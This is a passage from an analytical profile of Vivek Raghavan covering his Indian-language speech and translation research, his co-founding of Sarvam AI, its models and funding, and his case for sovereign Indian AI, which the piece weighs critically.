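Here sim is the cosine similarity, κ is a constant, and the sum runs over the true unit and the wrong ones. The loss is small only if c is much closer to the true unit than to the wrong ones. Another term stops the network from relying on only a few sound units. Engineers then add a layer that outputs letters and train it on less transcribed speech than they would otherwise need.

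Training on all 23 languages instead of Hindi alone reduced the word error rate in Hindi from 26.2% to 24.7%. The 5% decrease reported in the abstract is relative; the absolute decrease is 1.5 percentage points. The error rate in Tamil, which had only 40 hours of transcribed speech, fell more, from 30.1% to 26.3%.

A year later, the same seven people described their complete toolkit in *Vakyansh* (Chadha, Gupta and colleagues, 2022). Their software searched YouTube for openly available audio, cut it at the silences, discarded the noisiest 35% and kept no more than 90 minutes per speaker. Commercial speech-to-text services produced most of the transcripts. The team used several services because a model trained on transcripts from only one would learn to repeat its mistakes. Experts transcribed audio by hand for a few languages, with just seven hours for Malayalam.

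The team gathered 14,000 hours of audio and released speech recognisers for 18 languages. The Hindi recogniser, trained on 4,280 hours, got 11.5% of words wrong, and the Malayalam one got 47.5% wrong. The Maithili one got 12.2% wrong after training on 56 hours, but each language had its own test, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Chadha and colleagues also claimed 10,000 hours of transcribed speech, although the training sets they list add up to about 6,800.

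Six of the seven authors worked for Thoughtworks, a software consultancy. Raghavan, the last author on both papers, was the only one from EkStep, which provided the money and the computers. The acknowledgements thank him for support, guidance and mentoring. He seems to have been the project's sponsor and adviser, while the Thoughtworks engineers built the models.

Newer systems have replaced these models. *CodeVaani* (2025), a voice assistant for students learning to program, uses AI4Bharat's IndicConformer models. *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation* (2026) lists Sarvam's Saaras V3, which transcribes 22 languages in real time.

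### The translation papers

Ramesh, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2021) assembled *Samanantar*, a set of 49.7 million sentence pairs between English and 11 Indian languages. They took 12.4 million from earlier collections and mined the rest, mostly from the web.

The mining used LaBSE, a Google model that turns a sentence in any of 109 languages into a vector. Sentences with the same meaning get similar vectors, whatever their language. For each Indian-language sentence, the program looked for the closest of 100.6 million English sentences and kept the pair if the cosine similarity of their vectors was above 0.80. Checking all 100.6 million each time would have taken far too long, so the program sorted the English vectors into 100,000 clusters, compressed them, and searched only the 1,024 nearest clusters. The compressed vectors were accurate enough to find the best match but not to score it,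 so the program calculated the similarity from the full vectors before applying the threshold.

Annotators scored a sample from 0 to 5 for similarity of meaning, and the accepted pairs averaged 4.27. Many of the remaining errors were small, such as a wrong number or a semi-final in place of a quarter-final.

IndicTrans, a translation model the team trained on this data, beat nearly all the open models and, on most tests, Google and Microsoft too. Google was well ahead on FLORES, a test with a wider mix of subjects. From Hindi to English, it scored 44.2 against 37.9 for IndicTrans on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation.

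*IndicTrans2* extended the work to all 22 scheduled languages. The collection grew to 230 million pairs, 126 million of them new, and human translators wrote 644,000 of these. Finishing the training on a small human-translated set raised scores by an average of 2.1 points for translation into Indian languages. More mined data helped less. When the team discarded three quarters of the existing mined pairs for 11 languages as too noisy, the resulting model was as good or slightly better.

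On chrF++, a similar overlap measure, the finished model scored 2.8 points higher than Google when translating everyday conversation into Indian languages and about the same when translating it into English. It scored 34.6 for English to Santali, compared with 18.0 for the best earlier system. Gala and colleagues acknowledged that the model was still weak in Santali, Manipuri and Sindhi, and that their human evaluation covered only 100 sentences.

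Raghavan is fifteenth of 18 authors on *Samanantar*, which does not list individual contributions. *IndicTrans2* does list them, naming Jay Gala and Pranjal Chitale as lead authors and placing Raghavan only under "Project Conceptualization and Direction", with Mitesh Khapra, Pratyush Kumar and Anoop Kunchukuttan. Of those four, only Raghavan was not also a research lead. The "Raghavan AK" who worked on data mining for the paper is a different person.

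The *IndicTrans2* collection has overtaken *Samanantar*, but *Parallel Corpora for Machine Translation in Low-resource Indic Languages* (2025) still recommends *Samanantar* for its pairs between two Indian languages. General-purpose language models now do much of the translation that once needed a dedicated system.

### Why a company

Raghavan and Pratyush Kumar founded Sarvam in Bengaluru in August 2023. Kumar had done research at IBM and Microsoft, taught at IIT Madras and co-founded AI4Bharat.

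In a 2026 interview with Outlook Business, Raghavan said he had spent 15 years as a volunteer on India's digital public infrastructure, but "this time we decided that a company is the right way". He said the goal mattered more than the means. He said he would consider Sarvam successful once every Indian could get any service through a simple interface, and that this had never been a financial target. He also argued that people would believe in building difficult technology in India only after they saw it succeed there.

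The last point does support founding a company, but he did not explain why a non-profit could not have done the rest. Money was probably a large part of the reason. *CLSRIL-23* needed 16 graphics processors for about 100 hours, which a foundation could easily afford. Large language models cost far more. According to Outlook Business' *Changemakers 2024*, experts were advising Indian start-ups to build applications rather than models, because the country lacked the capital to develop its own.

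Raghavan thought applications were not enough. He told Chintapali (2025), in *Making GenAI For India Scale*, that India had to understand AI "from the ground up" and develop its own capabilities. In the Times of India's *Here's a big leap into use of GenAI in Indian languages*, he said he expected Indians to use generative AI mainly by talking to it in their own languages, so his earlier work on speech was directly useful.

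The founders described their plan to investors as a "UPI for AI", after India's payments system. They asked how they could deliver $10 worth of AI to each of 500 million Indians by 2030, a total of $5 billion.

### The first round and the division of work

Sarvam announced $41 million of funding in December 2023. *Indian Generative AI Startup Sarvam AI Raises $41M* (2023) reports that the sum combined a seed round and a Series A, though several other reports call it all a Series A. Lightspeed led the Series A and co-led the seed round with Peak XV. According to Rediff Money's *Sarvam AI Raises $41 Million for AI Innovation in India* (2023), the company called the funding the largest Series A by an Indian AI start-up, which somewhat overstates the record because the total includes seed money.

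The third investor was Khosla Ventures, as Bloomberg Law's *AI Startup Sarvam Raises $41 Million to Tap India Growth* (2023) confirms. Its head, Vinod Khosla, had chaired Khosla Labs and so had known Raghavan since at least 2012.

Kumar became chief executive and leads research, product development and overall strategy, according to Business Today. Raghavan's responsibilities are less clear, as the magazine calls him only a co-founder and stresses his background in public digital systems. He has given many of the company's interviews, and his years at UIDAI and Bhashini gave Sarvam experience of government that few start-ups have.

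### OpenHathi and Sarvam-1

Five days after the funding news, Sarvam released its first model, OpenHathi ("hathi" is Hindi for elephant). Sarvam built it by adapting Meta's open model Llama 2, using the version with 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Sarvam wanted to add Hindi to an existing model with as little text and computing as possible (Sarvam AI, *OpenHathi Series*, 2023). AI4Bharat contributed language resources and tests, and the start-up KissanAI supplied real conversations.

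Sarvam first added Hindi tokens to the tokeniser. The full vocabulary probably came to 48,000 tokens, since Llama 2 already had 32,000, although press reports give 48,000 as the number added. The new tokens started with random vectors, so Sarvam trained the model in two phases (Ritam Digital, 2023). The first aligned the new vectors with what the model had already learned. The second trained the model on Hindi and English together, so that it could use words in one language to predict words in the other. The training text also included Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many Indians type in Latin letters.

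Sarvam said OpenHathi matched GPT-3.5 in Indian languages, The Hindu reported, though Hindi was the only Indian language Sarvam had added. Sarvam described the abilities of a version it had trained further in-house, but released only the base model to the public. In the notes published with that model, *OpenHathi 7B Hi v0.1 Base*, Sarvam told users to train it for their own task first. Sarvam also warned that adding a new language to a model this way can make it lose some of its old one, according to IoT World Today's *AI Model for Hindi Speakers Outshines GPT 3.5T in Translations*. The approach was popular at the time, and AI4Bharat lists similar adaptations for Tamil, Kannada and Odia.

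In October 2024 Sarvam released Sarvam-1, a model trained from scratch for English and ten Indian languages, with its own tokeniser and a dataset of 2 trillion tokens. With only 2 billion parameters, it was small enough to run on devices such as phones. It outperformed versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma in Indian languages.

The company said Sarvam-1 needed 1.4 to 2.1 tokens per word in these languages, compared with 4 to 8 for existing models, according to Inc42's *Sarvam AI Launches Indic Language Model ‘Sarvam-1’*. Arimbur and colleagues later counted the tokens independently. The table divides their counts by GPT-4o's total for the same sentences in English.

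| | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Sarvam-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.8 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Marathi | 5.1 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Odia | 12.6 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| Urdu | 4.4 | 1.7 | 8.7 |

Sarvam-1 needed far fewer tokens per word than GPT-4, but OpenAI had released GPT-4o five months earlier. Compared with GPT-4o, Sarvam-1 used only about 15% fewer tokens in Hindi, though still two thirds fewer in Odia. It did much worse than GPT-4o in Urdu, which was not among the ten languages it supported. It also did worse in Hinglish, using 2.24 tokens per word to GPT-4o's 1.61, which was a drawback for a company that wanted to serve people as they actually write.

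Sarvam also found a customer in UIDAI, the authority that runs Aadhaar, on which Raghavan had worked earlier. *Changemakers 2024* reported that Sarvam said in late 2024 it was working with UIDAI on an AI system to run on the authority's own premises.

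## Sarvam's national role and the case for sovereign AI, 2025 to 2026

UIDAI made its work with Sarvam official in March 2025. Under the agreement, Sarvam's software would phone people who had used an Aadhaar service to ask how it went, and would warn them about suspicious attempts to use their identity. It would run inside UIDAI's own data centre, cut off from the internet. By August 2026 Sarvam's technology powered Aadhaar voice services in ten languages, according to Dhruvaraj (2026), in *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?*

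Raghavan had a possible conflict of interest because he was still a volunteer adviser to UIDAI when Sarvam began building the system. UIDAI later put him on its technology committee, when Sarvam was already a supplier. UIDAI could have chosen another supplier, since other Indian companies, such as Gnani.ai, also sell voice systems. As with Khosla Labs, the important question is whether he declared his interest and stayed out of the decision.

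### Public computing and Sarvam-M

In April 2025 Sarvam became the first start-up to win support from the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme that subsidises computing power and selects companies to build AI models in India. The programme has a five-year budget of ₹10,371.92 crore (a crore is ten million), or a little over $1 billion, according to Business Standard (2026). The government later chose eleven more organisations. Organiser's *Can Sarvam AI lead India’s Made in India Artificial Intelligence revolution?* (2026) puts Sarvam's share at ₹246.72 crore in money and computing. BharatGen, a consortium of universities, received four times as much.

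Sarvam trained its next models on 4,096 NVIDIA H100 processors, which the Indian company Yotta supplied under the programme. Raghavan has said the training would not have been possible without this grant. He told Business Today (2026) the models cost $25 million to $30 million. The government's support was worth about $27 million at the exchange rate at the time, so it may have covered most of the cost, but he did not say whether his figure included the subsidised computing.

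While that work was under way, Sarvam released Sarvam-M in May 2025. Sarvam built the 24-billion-parameter model by giving Mistral Small, an open model from the French company Mistral, further training in Indian languages, mathematics and programming. Deedy Das, a venture capitalist in the United States, pointed out that it had been downloaded only 23 times in two days. He called this "embarrassing" compared with Dia, a model by two Korean students that had about 200,000 downloads in a month. Outlook Business' *Sarvam's Indic AI model* gave Dia's figure as just over 160,000.

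The comparison was not very fair, because Dia turns text into expressive speech, including laughter and coughs, for a different audience, and two days is a short time. Some of Sarvam's defenders replied that Indians mostly prefer English online. If they are right, Sarvam has a bigger problem than one unpopular model, because its business depends on people wanting AI in their own languages. Raghavan has since cited a figure of 57% for the share who want this.

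Pratyush Kumar, Sarvam's other founder, later described a different measure of success in Business Today's *The Sarvam Moment* (2026). He said the company tracks how much of the knowledge for building a competitive language model it has developed in-house. By that measure, building a model that few people download can still be worthwhile practice. But Raghavan argues that Indian models will not improve fast enough unless people use them, which makes low uptake harder to dismiss.

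### The models of 2026

Sarvam presented two models, Sarvam-30B and Sarvam-105B, at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. They have 30 billion and 105 billion parameters and support India's 22 scheduled languages. The company trained both from scratch and released them under an open-source licence. Kumar said that the core team had about 15 people.

Both models use a mixture of experts. In an ordinary language model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of each layer into separate small networks, the experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. If x is the token's vector and the router picks k experts, the layer's output is

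y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + g_kE_k(x)

where each E is the output of one expert and each g is the weight that the router gives it. The unchosen experts do no work. In Sarvam-105B roughly a tenth of the parameters are active for any one token, so it needs far less computing per word than its size suggests.

Each model still has to keep all its experts in memory. At two bytes per parameter, the smaller model takes up 60 gigabytes and fits on a single H100, which has 80. The larger one takes up 210 gigabytes and needs at least three. This fits the division of work Raghavan described in his summit speech, in which the smaller model handles live conversation and the larger one handles complex reasoning and web searches (transcript in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty*, 2026).

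In the same speech he said that Sarvam-105B gave better results than OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Google's Gemini Flash, and beat DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model with more than six times as many parameters. These were the company's own comparisons, and the competing models were modest. OpenAI gives GPT-OSS away, Flash is Google's cheaper line, and R1 was already 13 months old. Raghavan acknowledged that the state of the art had moved on since R1. If his figures are right, a small team had got to within about a year of a leading open model, which is impressive for the money but still leaves a large gap.

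The gap has not closed. In November 2026 Sarvam began selling access to other companies' models alongside its own, including Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot. In early December Kimi led all open-weight models (those anyone can download) on an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, as Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The strongest closed models, from American companies, were even further ahead.

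### The June 2026 round

Press reports differ on the size of Sarvam's funding round because the company's 15 June announcement gave two totals. Sarvam sought $300 million and had secured $234 million of it in a "first close", at a valuation of $1.5 billion including the new money (Sarvam AI, *Announcing Series B*, 2026). HCLTech, one of India's largest IT services companies, invested $150 million. Bessemer Venture Partners also invested, as did earlier investors Khosla Ventures and Peak XV. Lightspeed, which had led the Series A, did not take part (Business Today, 2026). NVIDIA later added $75 million, bringing the round to about $309 million.

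At that valuation, HCLTech's investment buys about 10% of Sarvam and NVIDIA's about 5%. HCLTech sells software and services to banks, insurers and governments, some of which are nervous about sending sensitive data through American clouds. Dina (2026) explained in *Sarvam is India's newest AI unicorn after a $234m round* that an Indian-controlled model gives HCLTech something to offer these customers. The two companies also plan a $1.5 billion data centre in Odisha.

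Investors valued Sarvam at roughly 300 times its annual sales, a high price for a company of its size. Its revenue rose thirtyfold in the year to March 2026, but only to ₹45.1 crore, or about $5 million. In November Sarvam hired Sashikumar Sreedharan, the former head of Google Cloud in India, as president and chief business officer. Business Today's *Sarvam's next big bet* (2026) describes the hire as a shift in priorities from research towards sales. TIME magazine had put Raghavan on its list of the 100 most influential people in AI in August.

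### Why Raghavan wants Indian models

In his August 2025 column *India needs a sovereign AI ecosystem*, Raghavan (2025) wrote that AI models are becoming basic infrastructure for education, government, finance and science. He thinks a country of India's size must be able to build such models itself. He told the February summit that India will otherwise become a "digital colony".

He does not think the current foreign lead changes this. In the speech he called having the largest model or the fastest chip a "transitory" advantage and said that sovereignty matters more in the long run. He cited Aadhaar, where India replaced proprietary systems with its own. Aadhaar is a mixed precedent, because India designed and owns the system, but UIDAI hired foreign suppliers, including L-1 Identity Solutions of the United States and Morpho of France, to provide the software that matched fingerprints and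 irises. The project shows that a country can control a system without making every part. Biometric matching was also fairly mature by 2010, whereas AI models are still improving quickly, and a country that starts behind has to improve even faster to catch up.

The strongest evidence for Raghavan's position came in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models, as reported by Shaastra, the science magazine of IIT Madras. "We can't rely on anybody else," Raghavan told Agarwal (2026), in *Sarvam's Vivek Raghavan on why sovereign AI is no longer optional*. The order showed that foreign customers could lose access because of a decision in Washington that they had no influence over.

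It is less clear that India should respond by training models from scratch. An open-weight model on an Indian server keeps working whatever a foreign government decides, though India could lose access to the next version if the developer keeps it closed. The 2025 column has a reasonable answer, that India needs people who can keep up through "successive generations of AI systems"; downloading a finished model does not train them.

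Raghavan's other main argument is that when Indians use a foreign AI service, their queries leave the country and help to improve the foreign model, which then attracts more users. He made this argument at the Bengaluru Tech Summit on 17 November 2026. Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) quotes him: "We are exporting data and importing intelligence." He compared this to colonial India exporting cotton and importing cloth, and said heavy use of ChatGPT was nothing to be proud of. He had given a similar warning in October, according to Hindustan Times' *Sarvam AI co-founder warns India risks becoming a 'digital colony'* (2026).

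In March a column in Taipei Times (2026) raised the same concern, arguing that India, the second-biggest market for both ChatGPT and Claude, was worth more to their makers for training than for revenue. But while consumer services often train on conversations unless the user opts out, contracts with businesses usually forbid it. The cotton comparison also fails in one respect, because an Indian company can still record the same languages and voices after a foreign company has collected them. It cannot easily gain a large number of daily users, whose questions and complaints show where a model goes wrong. Raghavan is right that this advantage grows with use, and Sarvam needs it as much as OpenAI does.

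Nandan Nilekani, UIDAI's first chairman, took a different view from Raghavan and promoted India as the world's "use-case capital" for AI. Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026) compared the two positions after the American order and presented the order as support for Raghavan's. Their disagreement depends largely on whether good models will stay cheap and available to everyone. If they do, India gains most by building applications and letting others pay for training, but if access can disappear, some of the money spent on a weaker Indian model insures against that loss.

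### What India should own, and what government should pay for

Raghavan does not want India to make everything. In *The Sarvam Moment* he described AI as layers, with energy at the bottom, then chips, the skill of running them efficiently at scale, models, platforms and applications. He said India needs much more energy infrastructure and is weak at running large systems. Of chips he said, "We are not in that race today. We will have to import." He thought that might change in about five years.

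He insists that India should own computing centres, train its own models and run them there. "These tokens should run on our infrastructure first," he said in June. The 2025 column had already presented this as a matter of control and resilience rather than isolation.

He wants the government to keep subsidising computing, because he sees the IndiaAI Mission as only "a beginning", and he wants the country to give a handful of "national champions" enough public capital for the long term. He also thinks central and state governments should be a "buyer of first resort" for Indian models, buying early so that Indian companies have income and users while they improve.

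Some of this is already happening. Sarvam says its voice agents have collected information from 17 million farmers for the Ministry of Agriculture. But a ministry that must buy Indian may get a worse service. Public tenders could reduce this risk by setting a minimum quality standard for each language and testing every bidder against it.

In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, published in November 2026, Srinath Sridharan and Anand Venkatanarayanan object to the idea of AI champions. They cite an analysis by the news site ThePrint of 304 grants of subsidised computing. Sixteen grants to builders of foundation models accounted for ₹10.58 billion, or 83%, of the ₹12.75 billion committed. Researchers, students and fellows got 0.8%, and some of them received ₹18.

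Training a large model needs thousands of processors in one place, so an even split would produce no large models. But a share of 0.8% is hard to defend, especially for anyone who, like Raghavan, wants India to have people who understand AI from the foundations up. Many of those people will start as students who need a few processors for a few weeks.

### Foreign chips and investors

The American order to Anthropic also shows the weak point in Raghavan's plan, because a government that can cut off a model can restrict chip exports too. Sarvam had access to about 2,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell processors in August and wanted 10,000. According to NVIDIA's site, Sarvam also relies on NVIDIA's software to run its models efficiently. NVIDIA is now a shareholder in Sarvam.

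BasisPoint Insight's *India’s Sovereign AI Push Gets a Tailwind from Sarvam’s Round* made the same point in June, adding that several of Sarvam's investors are American venture firms and that $234 million is small for the field. The policy researcher Maya Sherman went further in Shaastra's *No country is fully sovereign in AI* (2026).

Raghavan accepts the dependence on chips. A company that rents a foreign model can lose it overnight, while processors already in an Indian data centre go on working for years, so an export ban would stop Sarvam from growing but would not shut it down. On investors, he pointed in June to the advantage of having an Indian technology company lead the round, but this is only a partial answer because most of the other named backers are foreign or have foreign roots. "Sovereign" is therefore a reasonable description of where Sarvam trains and runs its models, but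 it overstates India's control over the whole supply chain.

### The gap and the Chinese models

Raghavan said in June that the United States and China were "way ahead" and that India would need more investment. Jaspreet Bindra, founder of the consultancy AI & Beyond, admired what Sarvam had done with about 4,000 processors but thought Indians sometimes "take too much pride in frugality". By November Raghavan was making a partly similar argument. He announced that Sarvam would soon launch a trillion-parameter model for coding, cybersecurity, biomolecules and additive manufacturing, work that he said small models could not do.

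That same week Sarvam opened Token Factory, a service that runs AI models for developers on processors in India. Six of its eight models were Chinese and only one was Sarvam's own (Bordoloi, 2026, *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models*). Many Indians were dismayed that a company with public support was selling Chinese models while its founder warned about digital colonies.

Bordoloi defended the decision as a way to pay for research, but thought the complaint about public money had some merit. The service is consistent with much of what Raghavan has said. The queries stay in India, and neither the Chinese developers nor their government can turn off the downloaded models. The service fits less well with his February rule that sovereign models must not depend on any other model in the world. Also, when developers choose Kimi over Sarvam-105B, the Indian model doesn't get the use he says it needs.

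Running a model in India does not make it secure, either. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan report that criminals now charge about $1,000 a terabyte for prompts and answers stolen from companies that host AI models, and that some of this material contains passwords and details of bank networks. They say India has no mature security standard for such companies. Without one, customers largely have to trust Token Factory to protect their data.

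### Competing with free services

By May 2026, ChatGPT had 330 million monthly users in India, Gemini had 229 million, and Claude had 72 million, up from 13 million in December. Indians spent ₹112.8 crore on ChatGPT between April and June, two and a half times Sarvam's revenue for the whole previous financial year. Foreign models have also become better at Indian languages, as Raghavan acknowledged in November, so Sarvam's original advantage is shrinking.

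He has conceded that a start-up can hardly compete with free services for consumers, but he considers the competition unfair. He told Business Today in February that in any other industry, spending billions on a product and then giving it away "would be considered dumping". He said there should be "some policy response" but did not specify one.

In trade law, dumping means selling a product abroad for less than at home. ChatGPT also has a free version in the United States, so the basic service does not fit the definition. Special offers for Indian customers come closer to fitting it. Competition law could also apply to selling below cost, but a regulator would have to show that the purpose or likely effect was to drive out rivals. Any remedy that raised prices would first affect Indian users, many of whom could not pay.

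Sarvam has a better chance with customers who cannot use a foreign cloud. Hemant Mohapatra of Lightspeed said that rules for banks often require local data and hosting, and that defence systems may have to run without an internet connection. He still did not expect "default wins" with these customers, because large companies test competing products before they buy. He estimated total corporate spending on AI in India at no more than the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

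### His own interest

Almost everything Raghavan recommends would help Sarvam. The company is an obvious candidate for a national champion, it sells to government, and limits on free foreign services would weaken its competitors. He has been open about this, saying early government purchases would let "companies like us" pay the bills. He also told the summit he hoped many others would build world-class models in India, and Sarvam's open release of its models makes that easier.

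Raghavan's commercial interest is a reason to be careful with claims that only Sarvam can vouch for, such as its benchmark results. It is also a reason to be careful with the step from "India needs its own models" to "India should fund a few companies", because a public laboratory or a university consortium such as BharatGen could build the models instead. His interest does not make the argument for sovereign AI wrong. The American order happened regardless of who profits from it, and he was working on open Indian-language models before he co-founded Sarvam.

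### Safety, jobs and regulation

In February 2026, Outlook Business asked Raghavan when artificial general intelligence would arrive. He said the question was "not relevant", whether the answer was three years or ten. He expected change at a pace people do not yet understand, and called this "exciting and scary at the same time".

On jobs, he has mostly talked about helping people work better. Indian insurers, banks and phone companies employ millions of sales agents who speak regional languages, and he sees a market in giving them prompts and training as they talk to customers. He also talks about partly automating their work, so some of those jobs could be lost.

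The regulation Raghavan has asked for is economic. It would respond to free foreign services and favour Indian suppliers. Sarvam's planned trillion-parameter model makes safety a more practical concern for the company, because a capable model can help attackers as well as defenders in cybersecurity and biology, and an open model cannot be recalled once people have downloaded it. In Business Standard's report of his November speech, Raghavan did not say what safeguards the model would have or whether Sarvam would release it openly.
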